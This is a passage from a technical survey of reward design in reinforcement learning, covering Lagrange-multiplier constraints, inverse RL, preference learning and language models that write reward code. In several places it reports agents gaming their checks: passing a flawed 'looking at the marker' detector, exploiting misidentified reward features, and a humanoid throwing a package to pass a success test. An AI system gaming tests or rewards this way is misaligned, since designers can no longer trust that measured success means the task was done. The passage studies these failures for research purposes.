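The penalty for each step in lava is now 0.519 instead of 0.5, and it keeps growing until the frequency drops to 1%. If the agent then avoids lava completely, the next update lowers the multiplier by only $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. Undoing the increase from 0.5 to 0.519 takes 19 such updates, so under a strict limit the agent can stay overcautious for a long time.

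The multiplier can also oscillate. In the shortcut example, it rises while it is below 0.1, because the agent keeps taking the shortcut, and falls once it is above 0.1, because the agent switches to the detour. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats this as a control engineering problem and reports smaller oscillations with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

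Roy and colleagues used SAC, which learns from a replay buffer of old steps. In Arena, they updated the multipliers every 2,000 steps and measured the frequencies on only the latest 2,000 steps, because frequent updates on older data made the multipliers overshoot. They also trained a separate value network for each cost, so that changing a multiplier would not suddenly change what the networks had to predict.

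### Multiplier normalisation and the bootstrap constraint

A multiplier grows for as long as the agent exceeds its limit. If the agent is slow to learn how to comply, the penalty can become large enough to destabilise learning. Roy and colleagues provoked this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, then switching to a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the value network's errors diverged and performance collapsed.

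Their remedy, multiplier normalisation, computes the multipliers from adjustable parameters $z_k$ so that they always add up to less than 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k$$

The constant $a_0$ reserves a share of the total weight for the main reward, whose weight is $\lambda_0$. Updates now change $z_k$ instead of $\lambda_k$, so their size differs from that of the updates in the worked example. In the same test, the normalised multipliers and the value network's errors stayed bounded.

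Normalisation creates a new problem, because the weights have a fixed total and larger constraint weights leave less for the main reward. If five parameters $z_k$ are each 3 above $a_0$, the main reward's weight is $1/(1+5e^3)$, or about 1%. When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once, the agent met all of them but failed at the navigation task. It had learned a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a limit.

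They therefore added success as another constraint, requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. Its multiplier $\lambda_{K+1}$ grows while the agent falls short. Because success is a sparse signal, they also use this multiplier to increase the weight on the main reward, which includes a small shaping reward for getting closer to the goal. That weight becomes $\max(\lambda_0, \lambda_{K+1})$, and they call this a bootstrap constraint. When six parameters are each 3 above $a_0$, the change raises the weight from about 0.8% to 17%.

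| Environment | Limits on behaviour | Success constraint | Steps per run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 1 at a time | None | 3 million | Met each limit and solved the task |
| Arena | 5 | None | 10 million | Met the limits, failed the task |
| Arena | 5 | Ordinary | 10 million | Met the limits and solved the task |
| Arena | 5 | Bootstrap | 10 million | Same result, with much faster progress on the task |
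| OpenWorld | 4 | Bootstrap | Up to 50 million | Met the limits and solved the task |

The Arena results are averages over five runs. Its two extra limits allowed the agent to be off the ground for at most 40% of steps and to exceed a set speed for at most 1%. OpenWorld is a much larger map with buildings, mountains and pads that throw the agent into the air. Its lava limit was stricter, at 0.1% of steps, but the required success rate was only 80%.

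These agents met more requirements than the 343 penalised agents had faced, and did so without a search over weights. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agents with five limits trained for 10 million steps and the penalised ones for 3 million. In the thesis, Roy accepts that adjusting the multipliers lengthens each training run, but finds that the designer saves more time than this by revising the reward less often. Roy recommends constraints as the default. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) takes the idea further for robots by setting the task reward to zero and expressing the whole task as constraints.

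### Recent comparisons with penalties

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints whenever a requirement is non-negotiable, and compare them with penalties on a task outside reinforcement learning. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that level. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrange multiplier, 15 of them did. The classifier trained with a multiplier was 84% accurate at the required level, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. They acknowledge that a finer search might well find a suitable weight, but each additional value requires another training run.

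In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test in reinforcement learning. Their agents controlled heating and ventilation in simulated buildings and had to keep temperatures within a comfort band at low energy cost and carbon emissions. They trained PPO agents in three ways. One group had a fixed penalty for discomfort, and another had a Lagrange multiplier. For the third, a model of the building predicted the result of each action, and the software replaced any action that would leave the band with the nearest one that would not. This last method is called projection. The table gives losses per step in thousandths, measured on held-out scenarios:

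| Method | Total loss, 50,000 steps | Discomfort, 50,000 steps | Total loss, 3 million steps | Discomfort, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 | 21.9 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 93.2 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Projection | 61.4 | 0.14 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The fixed penalty was high enough in principle that the best policy under it would have met the requirement. It was about four times the requirement's shadow price, which is the extra energy and carbon needed to meet the requirement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agents failed to learn this policy because all parts of a building shared one reward, which diluted the effect of discomfort in any one part. The multiplier amplified that effect, rising from 1 to between 19 and 30 in the first 400,000 steps. A fixed weight of 20 might have done the same, but their comparison does not include one.

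The agents with a multiplier also didn't meet their training limit of 0.3 thousandths. At the end, their discomfort on the held-out scenarios was still several times that limit, and the multipliers were still rising. The figures for 3 million steps come from only two runs per method. They are better for the multiplier than for this particular penalty, but they don't show that the multiplier enforces a limit reliably.

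A penalty is the better choice when the designer would rather miss a target than make every sacrifice needed to meet it. Chen and colleagues showed this with a controller that plans using a model instead of learning a policy. When they rescored its runs to place very little value on comfort, the version with a penalty did up to 28% better than the version with a hard limit.

### Where constraints fall short

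The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded a limit, so the method involves violations during training. In the building test, agents with a multiplier initially caused about 150 times as much discomfort as those with projection. Such violations do no harm in a simulator, but they can damage a physical robot. Projection avoids most violations from the start, but it needs a model that predicts the outcome of each action. Its energy and carbon costs in the building test also began to rise after about 1.3 million steps, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not identify.

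Some limits can also be impossible to meet together. If every route to the goal includes 5 lava steps in every 100, no agent can reach the goal in 99% of episodes and keep its lava steps to 1%. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign of an impossible constraint. A normalised multiplier can't exceed 1, so the designer has to watch the observed frequencies instead.

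A limit on an average also permits rare but severe violations. The agent that takes the shortcut once in 20 trips meets the 1% limit, even though it spends 20 steps in lava on that trip. A yes-or-no cost ignores severity as well, so driving 1 km/h over a speed limit counts the same as driving 50 km/h over it. The designer can set a separate, stricter limit for severe cases, but very rare events are hard to measure. With a limit of one step in 10,000, a batch of 2,000 steps will usually contain no violation even if the agent is slightly over the limit. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for self-driving cars, replaces the single multiplier with one that depends on the state, so that the limit applies in each state instead of on average.

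Finally, the designer needs a program that detects each behaviour, and the agent can exploit a poor one. If the program for "looking at the marker" checks only the direction the agent faces, the agent passes even when a wall blocks its view of the marker. Some requirements are hard to detect at all. Roy gives the example of playing a game in an entertaining way, which nobody can measure directly and people often disagree about.

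## Learning a reward from demonstrations and comparisons

It is hard to write a formula for whether a game character plays in an entertaining way, but a person can demonstrate such play or pick the better of two clips. Demonstrations and comparisons can each be used to train a reward model, which then supplies the rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning. This spares the designer from writing a formula, but it requires human labels, and the reward model may learn something other than what the people meant.

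### What a demonstration leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which an expert's behaviour is optimal. Unlike behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, it produces a reward that can still guide the agent in situations the demonstrations never covered. If an expert driver's usual road is closed, an agent that has learned the destination can look for another route.

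Many rewards explain the same demonstration. Suppose an expert in the corridor from the earlier sections starts in cell 3 and walks right to the exit at cell 5. A reward of 10 at the exit and a reward of 1 there both explain this, with or without any potential-based shaping. So does a reward of 1 for every step to the right and −1 for every step to the left. Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal.

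These rewards lead to the same behaviour in this corridor but not in others. If the designer moves the exit to cell 0, an agent trained with the reward for exiting goes left, while one trained with the reward for steps to the right still goes right. A second demonstration, in a corridor with its exit on the left, would rule out the wrong reward.

Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the choice of reward by assuming that the expert follows a trajectory with probability proportional to $e^G$, where $G$ is the trajectory's return, at least when actions have predictable results. This rules out the zero reward, under which an expert would act at random. But each time the algorithm changes the reward, it has to work out how an agent with that reward would behave, which means solving a reinforcement learning problem at every step of the search.

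### Adversarial imitation

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) reduced the computation in each round by alternately training two networks, the agent's policy and a discriminator. The discriminator takes a state and an action and outputs the probability $D$ that they came from the expert. The policy receives a reward such as $-\ln(1-D)$, which is higher the more the action resembles the expert's.

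Suppose that in some state the expert goes right 80% of the time and the agent 50%. With equal numbers of examples from each, the best possible discriminator outputs $0.8/(0.8+0.5) \approx 0.62$ for going right and $0.2/(0.2+0.5) \approx 0.29$ for going left. The rewards are then 0.96 and 0.34, so the agent learns to go right more often. Once the agent matches the expert's 80%, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for both actions and the two rewards are equal. The final reward function therefore contains no information about the task, and the designer can't use it to train another agent.

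This reward is also always positive, so an agent can collect more of it by prolonging the episode, whether or not the expert did so. Kostrikov and colleagues described this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) and corrected it by also learning a reward for the time after an episode ends. Their method reused stored steps and needed, on average, about a tenth as many environment steps as earlier adversarial methods. Adversarial imitation still requires many environment steps, even though it needs few demonstrations.

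A method in Roy's thesis, ASAF, removes the reinforcement learning altogether. Barde, Roy and colleagues first published it in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020). They build the discriminator out of two policies, the agent's current policy $\pi_G$ and an adjustable one, $\tilde\pi$:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\prod_t \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \prod_t \pi_G(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

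The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel, and the algorithm can compute $D$ without knowing them. It trains $\tilde\pi$ so that $D$ separates the expert's trajectories from the agent's as well as possible. In the example above, the best output for going right was 0.62, and this formula produces that number only when $\tilde\pi$ goes right 80% of the time. The $\tilde\pi$ in the best discriminator is therefore the expert's policy. The algorithm copies $\tilde\pi$ into the agent, collects new episodes and repeats.

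Barde, Roy and colleagues tested ASAF on classic control problems, simulated robots and the game Pommerman, and found it competitive with the usual imitation methods. They estimate that dropping the reinforcement learning phase halves the work of implementing and running adversarial imitation. The agent still has to act in the environment to supply the trajectories for comparison. ASAF produces a policy rather than a reward for reaching the exit, so an agent trained in one corridor has no reward to guide it when the exit moves.

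### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses such judgements in a loop:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the software stores what happened.
2. The software picks two short clips, usually of equal length, and shows them to a person.
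3. The person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good.
4. The software trains the reward model on all the answers so far.
5. The agent trains on the reward model's output, and the loop starts again until the label budget runs out.

To learn from the answers, the reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into predicted preferences. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. If $\hat G_1$ and $\hat G_2$ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

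$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\hat G_1}}{e^{\hat G_1} + e^{\hat G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat G_1 - \hat G_2)}}$$

For predicted returns of 3 and 1, this gives $20.1/(20.1+2.7) \approx 0.88$. The formula applies Ziebart and colleagues' assumption about experts to a choice between two trajectories.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer. If she prefers the first clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.88 \approx 0.13$, and the gradient moves the two returns further apart. If she prefers the second, the loss is $-\ln 0.12 \approx 2.1$, and the gradient moves them closer together and is about seven times as large. One mistaken answer can therefore undo several correct ones. Muslimani and colleagues designed their Soft-TAC loss to reduce this problem.

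A person's preference applies to a whole clip, but the reward model has to score each step. It can learn which steps mattered only because similar steps appear in many clips, some preferred and some not.

Comparisons, like demonstrations, don't fully determine the reward. The formula depends only on the difference between the returns, so adding 0.2 to the reward of every step doesn't change its predictions if the clips have equal length. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the learned function as a proxy, one of a class of rewards that the comparisons can't distinguish. A wrong constant can change the best policy if the agent can end an episode early, as can subtracting an average from the rewards.

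### From thousands of labels to fifty

Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the loop works with neural networks. People compared clips that were one to two seconds long and covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

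For tasks that came with a reward function, Christiano and colleagues could also use scripted labels, where a program picks the clip with the higher true return. On simulated robots, agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, and agents trained with 1,400 scripted labels did slightly better. They suspect the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

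Human judgement could also add such shaping. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the score rises when the agent overtakes other cars, which an untrained agent rarely does. People preferred clips in which the agent made any progress towards overtaking, and an agent trained on their preferences beat one trained on the score with the same algorithm. As in Sorg's experiments, a reward other than the designer's objective was easier to learn from.

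Agents did worse in other games. In Qbert, agents trained on human labels didn't get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips showed only early behaviour, so the reward model had to extrapolate to better play.

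In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) reduced the number of labels needed with two changes. First, the agent seeks out unfamiliar states before anyone gives a label, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching. Second, the software recalculates the rewards of all stored steps whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old experience, which Christiano's algorithms discarded. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 human comparisons, and a four-legged one learned to wave a front leg from 200.

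*PEBBLE* also gives an example of comparisons making behaviour more faithful. The standard reward for a simulated two-legged walker is highest when it moves fast with an upright posture, and the agent achieved this by hopping on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both legs.

Most experiments since then have used scripted labels, because they cost nothing. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark, *B-Pref*, to test algorithms on imperfect labels. Its simulated teachers can choose at random when two clips are close, give the wrong answer 10% of the time, skip pairs in which neither clip is any good, or give the most weight to the end of a clip. Algorithms that did well with a perfect teacher often did much worse with one that made mistakes, which fits the lopsided gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

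### Saving environment steps

Nabail and colleagues try to make better use of the agent's practice while it is still receiving labels. Their agent learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with those predictions. It has several copies each of the reward model, the prediction model and the value function, and it treats disagreement between the copies as a sign of uncertainty. To choose an action, it imagines many sequences of $H$ steps and scores each one:

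$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left( \mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t \right) + \gamma^H \left( \mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H \right)$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the average predicted reward and $\mu^q$ the average predicted value of what follows the last imagined step. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward ($r$), the environment ($d$) and the value ($q$), and the weights $\lambda$ adjust automatically during training. The agent therefore favours behaviour that is promising or poorly understood. When choosing clips for comparison, the software similarly favours those with a high but uncertain predicted reward. When the label budget runs out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary policy that it has trained in parallel.

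They tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail. Its success rate averaged 76.1% over a million environment steps of training. A version without the uncertainty terms or the method's way of choosing clips averaged 62.6%, and two earlier methods without planning averaged 61.6% and 60.8%. Because these averages cover all of training, they mainly reflect how early an agent learned the task. The label budgets were the usual ones for these benchmarks, so the method's main benefit was that it needed fewer environment steps.

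Much of this came from the choice of clips. Without it, the average fell to 69.3%, whereas removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered it only to 75.5%. These comparisons use five runs per task, and the results varied widely. Nabail and colleagues also tuned the planning horizon for each task, which methods without planning can't do. A script generated all the labels.

### Ten labels and a large pile of recordings

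*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents VOTP, a method that needs only ten comparisons. It requires a large existing set of recorded behaviour, and uses the ten answers to label thousands of unlabelled pairs. The agent learns from the recordings without taking any new environment steps.

A network trained on videos of everyday human activities first converts each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar behaviour gets similar numbers. An optimal transport algorithm then matches unlabelled clips with labelled ones at the lowest total distance, allowing partial matches. Suppose there is one labelled pair, with a worse clip W and a better clip B, and one unlabelled pair, x and y. The algorithm produces these match weights:

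| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| W (worse) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B (better) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The evidence that x corresponds to W and y to B is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, and the evidence for the reverse is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Dividing the difference, 0.15, by the maximum of 0.25 for a perfect match gives a score of 0.6 in favour of y. With ten labelled pairs, the method adds up the evidence from all ten. It discards pairs with scores near zero and trains the reward model on the rest together with the real labels.

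Luu and colleagues tested VOTP on four datasets of simulated hopping and walking robots and four Meta-World tasks. The scores below are averages. For the hopping and walking robots, 100 is roughly expert performance, and for Meta-World the score is the percentage of successful attempts. The averages for zero reward come from their separate results for each dataset.

| Reward used for training | Hopping and walking | Meta-World |
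|---|---|---|
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0 |
| Zero for every step | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Model fitted to 10 labels | 65.3 | 31.0 |
| Model fitted to 10 labels plus VOTP's guesses | 92.8 | 67.6 |

On Meta-World, an agent that learned from recordings with a reward of zero, and so only imitated them, did better than one trained with a reward model fitted to ten labels, so a poor reward can be worse than none. VOTP closed most of the performance gap between imitation and training with the true reward. Luu and colleagues found that its guesses agreed with the true reward for at least 90% of pairs in six of the seven datasets they checked, but for only 67% in the seventh, where the arm sweeps a puck into a hole.

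They also replaced the scripted labels with human ones on seven of the datasets. The average score fell from 78.6 to 75.5. The two walking datasets account for the whole drop, and the Meta-World results barely changed. On one of the walking datasets, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, below the 100.7 from a reward of zero. With only five runs per setting, that order could be luck, but there is no sign that the human labels helped on that dataset. On an eighth dataset, for the hopping robot, no method had trained well with scripted labels, but VOTP scored 91.1 with ten human labels, slightly above the 87.5 with the true reward.

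A real robot arm trained with VOTP on five human comparisons lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, and with ten comparisons it opened a drawer in seven of ten. With reward models fitted to the same comparisons but without VOTP's predictions, the arm succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Active querying is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by having people compare the pairs of clips from which the reward model should learn most. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Their tests suggested that on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

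A more principled rule measures expected information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward model. Suppose two reward models are equally plausible. For one pair of clips, the first model predicts a 90% chance that a person prefers clip 1, and the second predicts 10%. The combined prediction is 50%, so the answer has the maximum uncertainty of 1 bit. Under each model alone, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. For another pair, both models predict 50%. The answer is just as uncertain, but the expected information gain is zero because each possible answer is equally likely under both models. A rule that picks the pairs with the most uncertain answers can't distinguish these two pairs.

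The calculation needs many plausible reward models, and training a separate network for each is slow. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) use an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Their filter, PreferenceEKF, tracks the reward model's weights and treats each label as a measurement. Tracking the uncertainty of every weight would take too much memory, so it tracks only the 200 combinations of weights that changed most during a short warm-up. Each new label updates the estimate and its uncertainty, from which the software can draw as many plausible reward models as it needs. Training took 12 minutes with this method and 13 hours with the slowest alternative.

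Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 sets of recorded behaviour, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each reward model received 8 warm-up labels and 60 queries. A script produced the labels, 5% to 15% of which were wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out labels better than three of the four methods they compared it with, and about as well as the fourth, which was the slowest.

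Choosing the queries contributed little to that. Active queries raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01 over random ones on the paper's measure of how quickly predictions improved (p = 0.077). A group of five separately trained networks showed the clearest benefit, 0.12, but still did worse overall. With labels from crowd workers, active queries did not beat random ones for any of the five methods, and none of the methods predicted the labels well.

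Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the workers, because their method assumes one person with one set of preferences. Another reason may be that the pairs that are hardest for a reward model to predict are often also the hardest for people to judge. A scripted teacher can rank two almost equal clips by the third decimal of their returns, so active querying may look better in simulation than it would in practice. *UBP2* also used scripted labels to measure its gain from choosing clips.

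More surprisingly, reward models that predicted more accurately did not produce better policies. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the reward models from all five methods, the policies performed about equally well, at or slightly below the level of policies trained on the true reward. Label efficiency and prediction accuracy are therefore both incomplete measures of a reward model's quality.

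### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

Suppose people compare clips of a robot feeding someone with a spoon. In the good clips, the spoon reaches the mouth and the arm also happens to move slowly. A reward model that has learned to reward slow movement will predict their choices almost perfectly, even on held-out clips, because the two features go together there too, but an agent trained on this reward will stop moving.

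Tien, He and colleagues studied this failure, which they call causal confusion, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In several simulated tasks, including some in which a robot assists a person, they trained reward models with very low error on held-out comparisons. Policies trained on those models earned high predicted rewards but low true rewards. Wrong labels, missing information about the state, and irrelevant features that correlated with good behaviour all made the problem worse.

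The held-out comparisons fail as a test because they come from the same clips as the training comparisons. Training a policy breaks the correlation, since the agent seeks the highest predicted reward and reaches states that no clip showed. Christiano's loop therefore keeps collecting labels on the agent's latest behaviour. A person will reject a clip of the motionless feeding robot, and the reward model then has to be refitted to account for that label. Methods that learn only from recordings lack this correction. Even with fresh labels, training can optimise a policy too far against the reward model, so designers have to watch for this over-optimisation.

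Luu and colleagues tested VOTP with distracting lighting, textures and moving backgrounds. The average success rate on two Meta-World tasks stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% without distractions. But the distractions were unrelated to whether a clip was good, so the test shows that the video network can ignore irrelevant changes. It doesn't cover the harder case, where an irrelevant feature is correlated with success.

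### Do people compare reward or regret?

Most methods that use the Bradley-Terry formula assume that people judge each clip by its total reward. For example, two one-step clips from the corridor might both start in cell 3, with the agent stepping right, towards the exit, in one and left in the other. Neither clip contains any reward, so the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, but nearly everyone would prefer the step to the right.

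Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. The regret of a clip is how much worse the agent did than it could have done from the same starting point. In an environment without randomness, and leaving out discounting, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right)$$

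where $V^*$ is the return under the best policy. A clip in which every action is the best available has a regret of zero, whether or not it contains any reward. In a study with human participants, who compared clips of a vehicle in a simple grid world, the regret model predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and rewards learned with it produced better policies.

Fitting a reward under the regret model is harder. The formula contains the optimal value function, which changes whenever the reward does, so fitting again requires solving the compute-heavy inner problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods still assume summed reward and work reasonably well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explained why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023).

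If people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes summed reward, the network learns the optimal advantage function. The advantage of an action is what it costs compared with the best action in the same state, so it is zero for the best action and negative for all others:

$$A^*(s,a) = r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The advantage is the task reward plus a shaping reward with $V^*$ as the potential. By Ng's theorem, an agent trained on the advantage as its reward still has the same best policy, and it benefits from the potential that Ng and colleagues recommended. In the corridor, each step towards the exit earns 0 and a step away from it earns about −0.20.

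People might also judge a clip by where it leads without making allowance for where it began. For one-step clips, the network would then learn $r + \gamma V^*(s')$, which is close to the case that Marklund and colleagues warn about. The three assumptions lead to very different returns in the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent starting in cell 3:

| What people compare | Finishing | Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 |
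|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | 9.90 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 | −9.90 |
| Reward plus the value of the final state | 19.80 | 985 |

An agent finishes under the first two rows and moves back and forth forever under the third. The only difference between the last two rows is the subtraction of the starting state's value. Whether people make that subtraction has to be tested, and the answer may vary with the task and the wording of the question. The Montezuma's Revenge agent that stayed at the top of its ladder suggests that people don't always make it.

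Learning the advantage is safe only if the network learns the correct constant offset. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal an error in this constant. If the learned function is 0.2 too high at every step, shuttling is worth 10.1 and finishing only 0.4. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this by including clips that continue past the end of an episode, where the true advantage is known to be zero, so the network can learn the constant. Kostrikov and colleagues did much the same for imitation.

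They would rather not use the advantage as a reward. An agent that knows the advantage of each action can choose the action with the highest, with no further reinforcement learning, and a constant error in the advantages doesn't change that choice. Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and colleagues published in 2024, uses this idea to train a policy directly from comparisons. In Luu and colleagues' tests with ten labels, it scored 26.8 on the hopping and walking robots, while a reward model fitted to the same labels scored 65.3. On Meta-World, it scored 42.4 and the reward model scored 31.0. These results suggest that skipping the reward model is not a reliable way to save labels, though ten labels are too few to settle which account of human judgement is right.

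### Asking for reasons

A comparison shows which clip someone prefers but not why. If one car is faster and the other stays off the grass, the reward model receives the same label whether the person chose the second car for staying off the grass or for steering more smoothly. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) also ask people for the reason.

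DROPJ is a method for settings where practice is dangerous. It first trains a world model, a network that predicts the next image from the current one and the driver's action, on recordings of past driving. A person then drives in this learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately makes some mistakes. The software cuts the drives into clips and asks about pairs of them. To drive the real car, the agent tries many sequences of actions in the world model and begins carrying out the one with the highest predicted reward.

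For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe, and states a preference only if both are. The answers become labels between 0 and 1:

| First clip | Second clip | Preference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Not asked | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | First | 0.75 |
| Safe | Safe | Equal | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Not asked | 0.5 |

Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest these weights as a sensible choice, but the designer can set others. If there are several kinds of danger, such as grass, potholes and other cars, each kind gets its own weight, and the most serious kind in the pair determines the label.

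Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.75 trains the reward model to predict a 75% preference, which it does when the two returns differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A label of 1 corresponds to certainty, which no finite difference can produce, so training keeps pushing the returns apart. Ordinary preference learning would give both pairs a label of 1. With these weights, using the reasons therefore leaves the safety comparisons unchanged and weakens the others, so a preference for speed has less effect on the learned reward than a preference for staying on the road.

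Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ with real users on a car racing game and a harder version with potholes and other cars. They report that having a person drive in the learned simulator greatly reduced computing time compared with other ways of producing clips. Earlier methods searched for informative clips by optimisation while the person waited. Preferences led to substantially better driving than other kinds of feedback. Adding reasons could make the driving significantly safer, or shift it towards the kind of safety the user cared about most, though performance or other kinds of safety sometimes got worse.

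They also offer a proof that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritise safety. They argue that labels further from 0.5 produce larger gradients while the model is still unsure, so training fits the safety comparisons more closely. This argument applies to the reward model's fit and doesn't limit how often the car crashes. Because the agent still adds up predicted rewards, enough progress along the track can outweigh a time step on the grass.

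In the table's last row, where both clips are unsafe, the label is 0.5 however much they differ, so the reward model learns that brushing the kerb is as bad as driving across a field. The version with several weights fixes this by allowing a preference between two unsafe clips, but it requires a more complicated question. The whole method also depends on the recordings, because the world model can only show a crash convincingly if they include something similar. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore recommend including past failures or staged accidents, such as a car rolling gently into a foam barrier.

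## Having a language model write the reward code

Reward models need demonstrations or comparisons from people, and a designer can't easily read or edit what the model has learned. A language model can instead turn a short description of the task into a reward function written as ordinary code. The code runs fast enough for thousands of parallel simulations, and when an agent misbehaves, the designer can find the faulty line and change it.

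### The search loop

A language model's first attempt is often poor, so most methods put it in a loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the steps that most of them share:

1. The language model receives the task description and information about the environment, often its source code, and writes several candidate reward functions.
2. The software checks that each one runs.
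3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each candidate.
4. The software scores the trained agents, either with a benchmark's own measure of success or by showing videos to a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.
5. The language model receives the best candidate with its training results and writes revised versions, and the loop starts again.

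In one recorded round, the language model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a simulated robot arm to press a button. All of them ran without errors. After a million environment steps of training on each, the agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

That run used Eureka, a method Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. Eureka keeps the candidate whose agent scored highest. It also gives the language model data on how each part of the reward changed during training, such as the terms for reaching the button and for pressing it. A term that hardly changes gives the agent little to learn from, so the language model can rescale or replace it.

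Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with ones that human experts had written. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eureka matched or beat the experts on standard movement and manipulation tasks. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer language model, GPT-5, on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Agents trained on Eureka's rewards succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the benchmark's own dense rewards and 17% for a sparse reward for success. However, the comparison favoured Eureka, which tried 20 rewards per task with the learning algorithm used in the test, while nobody revised the benchmark's human-written rewards for that algorithm.

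Eureka selects rewards by success rate, so the designer needs a program that detects success before the search can begin. Benchmarks supply one, but a new task may not have one. Selecting rewards this way also makes the success rate part of training, so it is no longer an independent check on the result. If an agent can pass the success check without doing the task, the search will favour rewards that lead it to do so, and the designer will need a second measure to notice.

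### Scoring behaviour against an instruction

Lee and colleagues give an example from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. The instruction was to walk behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka produced an agent that threw the package to the target instead, and this passed the success check.

Their method, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), scores behaviour against the instruction instead. They state the problem as a set of five elements and a goal:

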